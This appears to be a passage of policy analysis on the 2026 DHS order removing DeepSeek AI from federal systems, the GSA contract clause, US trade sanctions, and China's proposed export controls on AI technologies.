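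The order is dated 24 July 2026, but the department published it only on 20 October, as Nagle (2026) notes in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception. If that period began on the order's date, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the order was published. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the department did not explain how to count the days.

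Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service, so they don't apply to an American company that runs the weights on American servers. The department warned that DeepSeek collects personal information when people open accounts and may track their devices, and that sensitive data in prompts could go to China, where the authorities have broad powers to obtain it. It also cited research that found critical flaws in the iPhone app.

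Only one of the reasons Bot Mutiny quotes clearly applies, a warning that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". A file of weights is mostly a very long list of numbers, so hidden malware in the usual sense seems unlikely if the host takes normal precautions. But CAISI had found that agents based on DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack, and changing the host doesn't fix that. Removing those agents from government systems is sensible, even if the department could have explained the danger better.

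The scope of the ban on derived products is unclear. Brand and Lambert asked whether it would cover Nvidia's Nemotron models. If it did, it would affect a great many products. Agencies will also struggle to find everything the ban covers, which Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, called a major tracking problem. A supplier may not know which models its own suppliers used.

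The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, proposed a softer rule, a contract clause that would require suppliers to use American language models as much as possible. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, the revised draft allows incidental foreign components, including open-source ones, that create no security or foreign-control risk. Suppliers who read both documents may be unsure whether a small model derived partly from DeepSeek counts as incidental or is forbidden.

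### Limits on official use

Officials gave reasons of three kinds, and a ban on government devices works differently for each:

- **Data security.** This was by far the most common reason. A ban works well here, because an official who doesn't use DeepSeek's service can't send it secrets.
- **Censorship.** A ban keeps slanted answers out of government work, but the public can still get them.
- **Dangerous misuse.** Hardly any government mentioned this, and the bans do almost nothing about it. Attackers don't usually work on government computers.

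The bans did not stop the models from spreading. Downloads rose 11-fold in the same year that about a dozen governments and agencies imposed bans. Almost none of the bans were meant to stop the spread. The Homeland Security order, for example, leaves private businesses and individuals free to use DeepSeek, according to IANS.

Trade sanctions wouldn't recall the weights either. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, but it has no direct effect on what they release. Z.ai is on the list and still published the weights of its GLM-5.3 model in October 2026. The Miami Herald reported in June 2026 that the department had added no one to the list since October 2025 and would not comment on DeepSeek.

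A government that wanted to limit the spread could order American sites such as Hugging Face to remove Chinese models. That would inconvenience researchers and honest businesses, who would mostly comply, but determined attackers could still get the same files from Chinese sites or from one another.

### China's proposal to license exports

The Chinese government is much better placed to limit the spread of Chinese models because it can act before a company publishes the weights. On 16 October 2026, four days before Homeland Security published its order, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies.

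The draft would prohibit some technology exports and restrict others, for which exporters would need a licence. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited exports include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that China would also prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding security flaws.

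The commerce ministry gave misuse as one of its reasons, citing systems that could write and modify malicious software on their own and threaten critical infrastructure (*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, a Reuters report in AsiaOne, 2026). This is much closer to what worries people who want to slow AI down than anything in the Homeland Security order.

The ministry left out foreign customers' use of Chinese models through apps, websites and paid services, but included the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology. That is the right way round for preventing misuse, since a company can cut off a customer but can't take back a copy. (It also suits Chinese companies that want to sell their services abroad.)

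However, the draft is lenient towards open source. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Brand and Lambert took "simplified" to mean automatic approval and thought that people had overreacted to the proposal. Others whose judgement they trust suspected that Beijing mainly wanted to prevent deals like the sale of the Chinese start-up Manus to a Western company.

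If approval is automatic, DeepSeek could publish V5 as freely as it published R1. The scope of the ban depends on how officials treat a general model that is good at hacking. Nearly every strong programming model can write malicious code, so a strict reading would cover most of China's best models, while a loose one would cover only specialised tools.

The proposal could still matter because it gives Beijing a system it can tighten later. Exporters had to start registering some transfers on the day the ministries published the draft, before the public consultation closed on 15 November. Reuters had reported in July that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models.

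Beijing's motives are mixed. Cui Fan, a trade professor quoted by Global Times, spoke of stopping foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technology, and another analyst called the AI controls a way to prevent proliferation. The motive makes little difference to the spread of dangerous abilities, because refusing a licence keeps the weights off the internet whether the government wants to protect China's commercial lead or fears cyberattacks. Without the weights, outsiders would find it much harder to test the best Chinese models as thoroughly as they tested R1.
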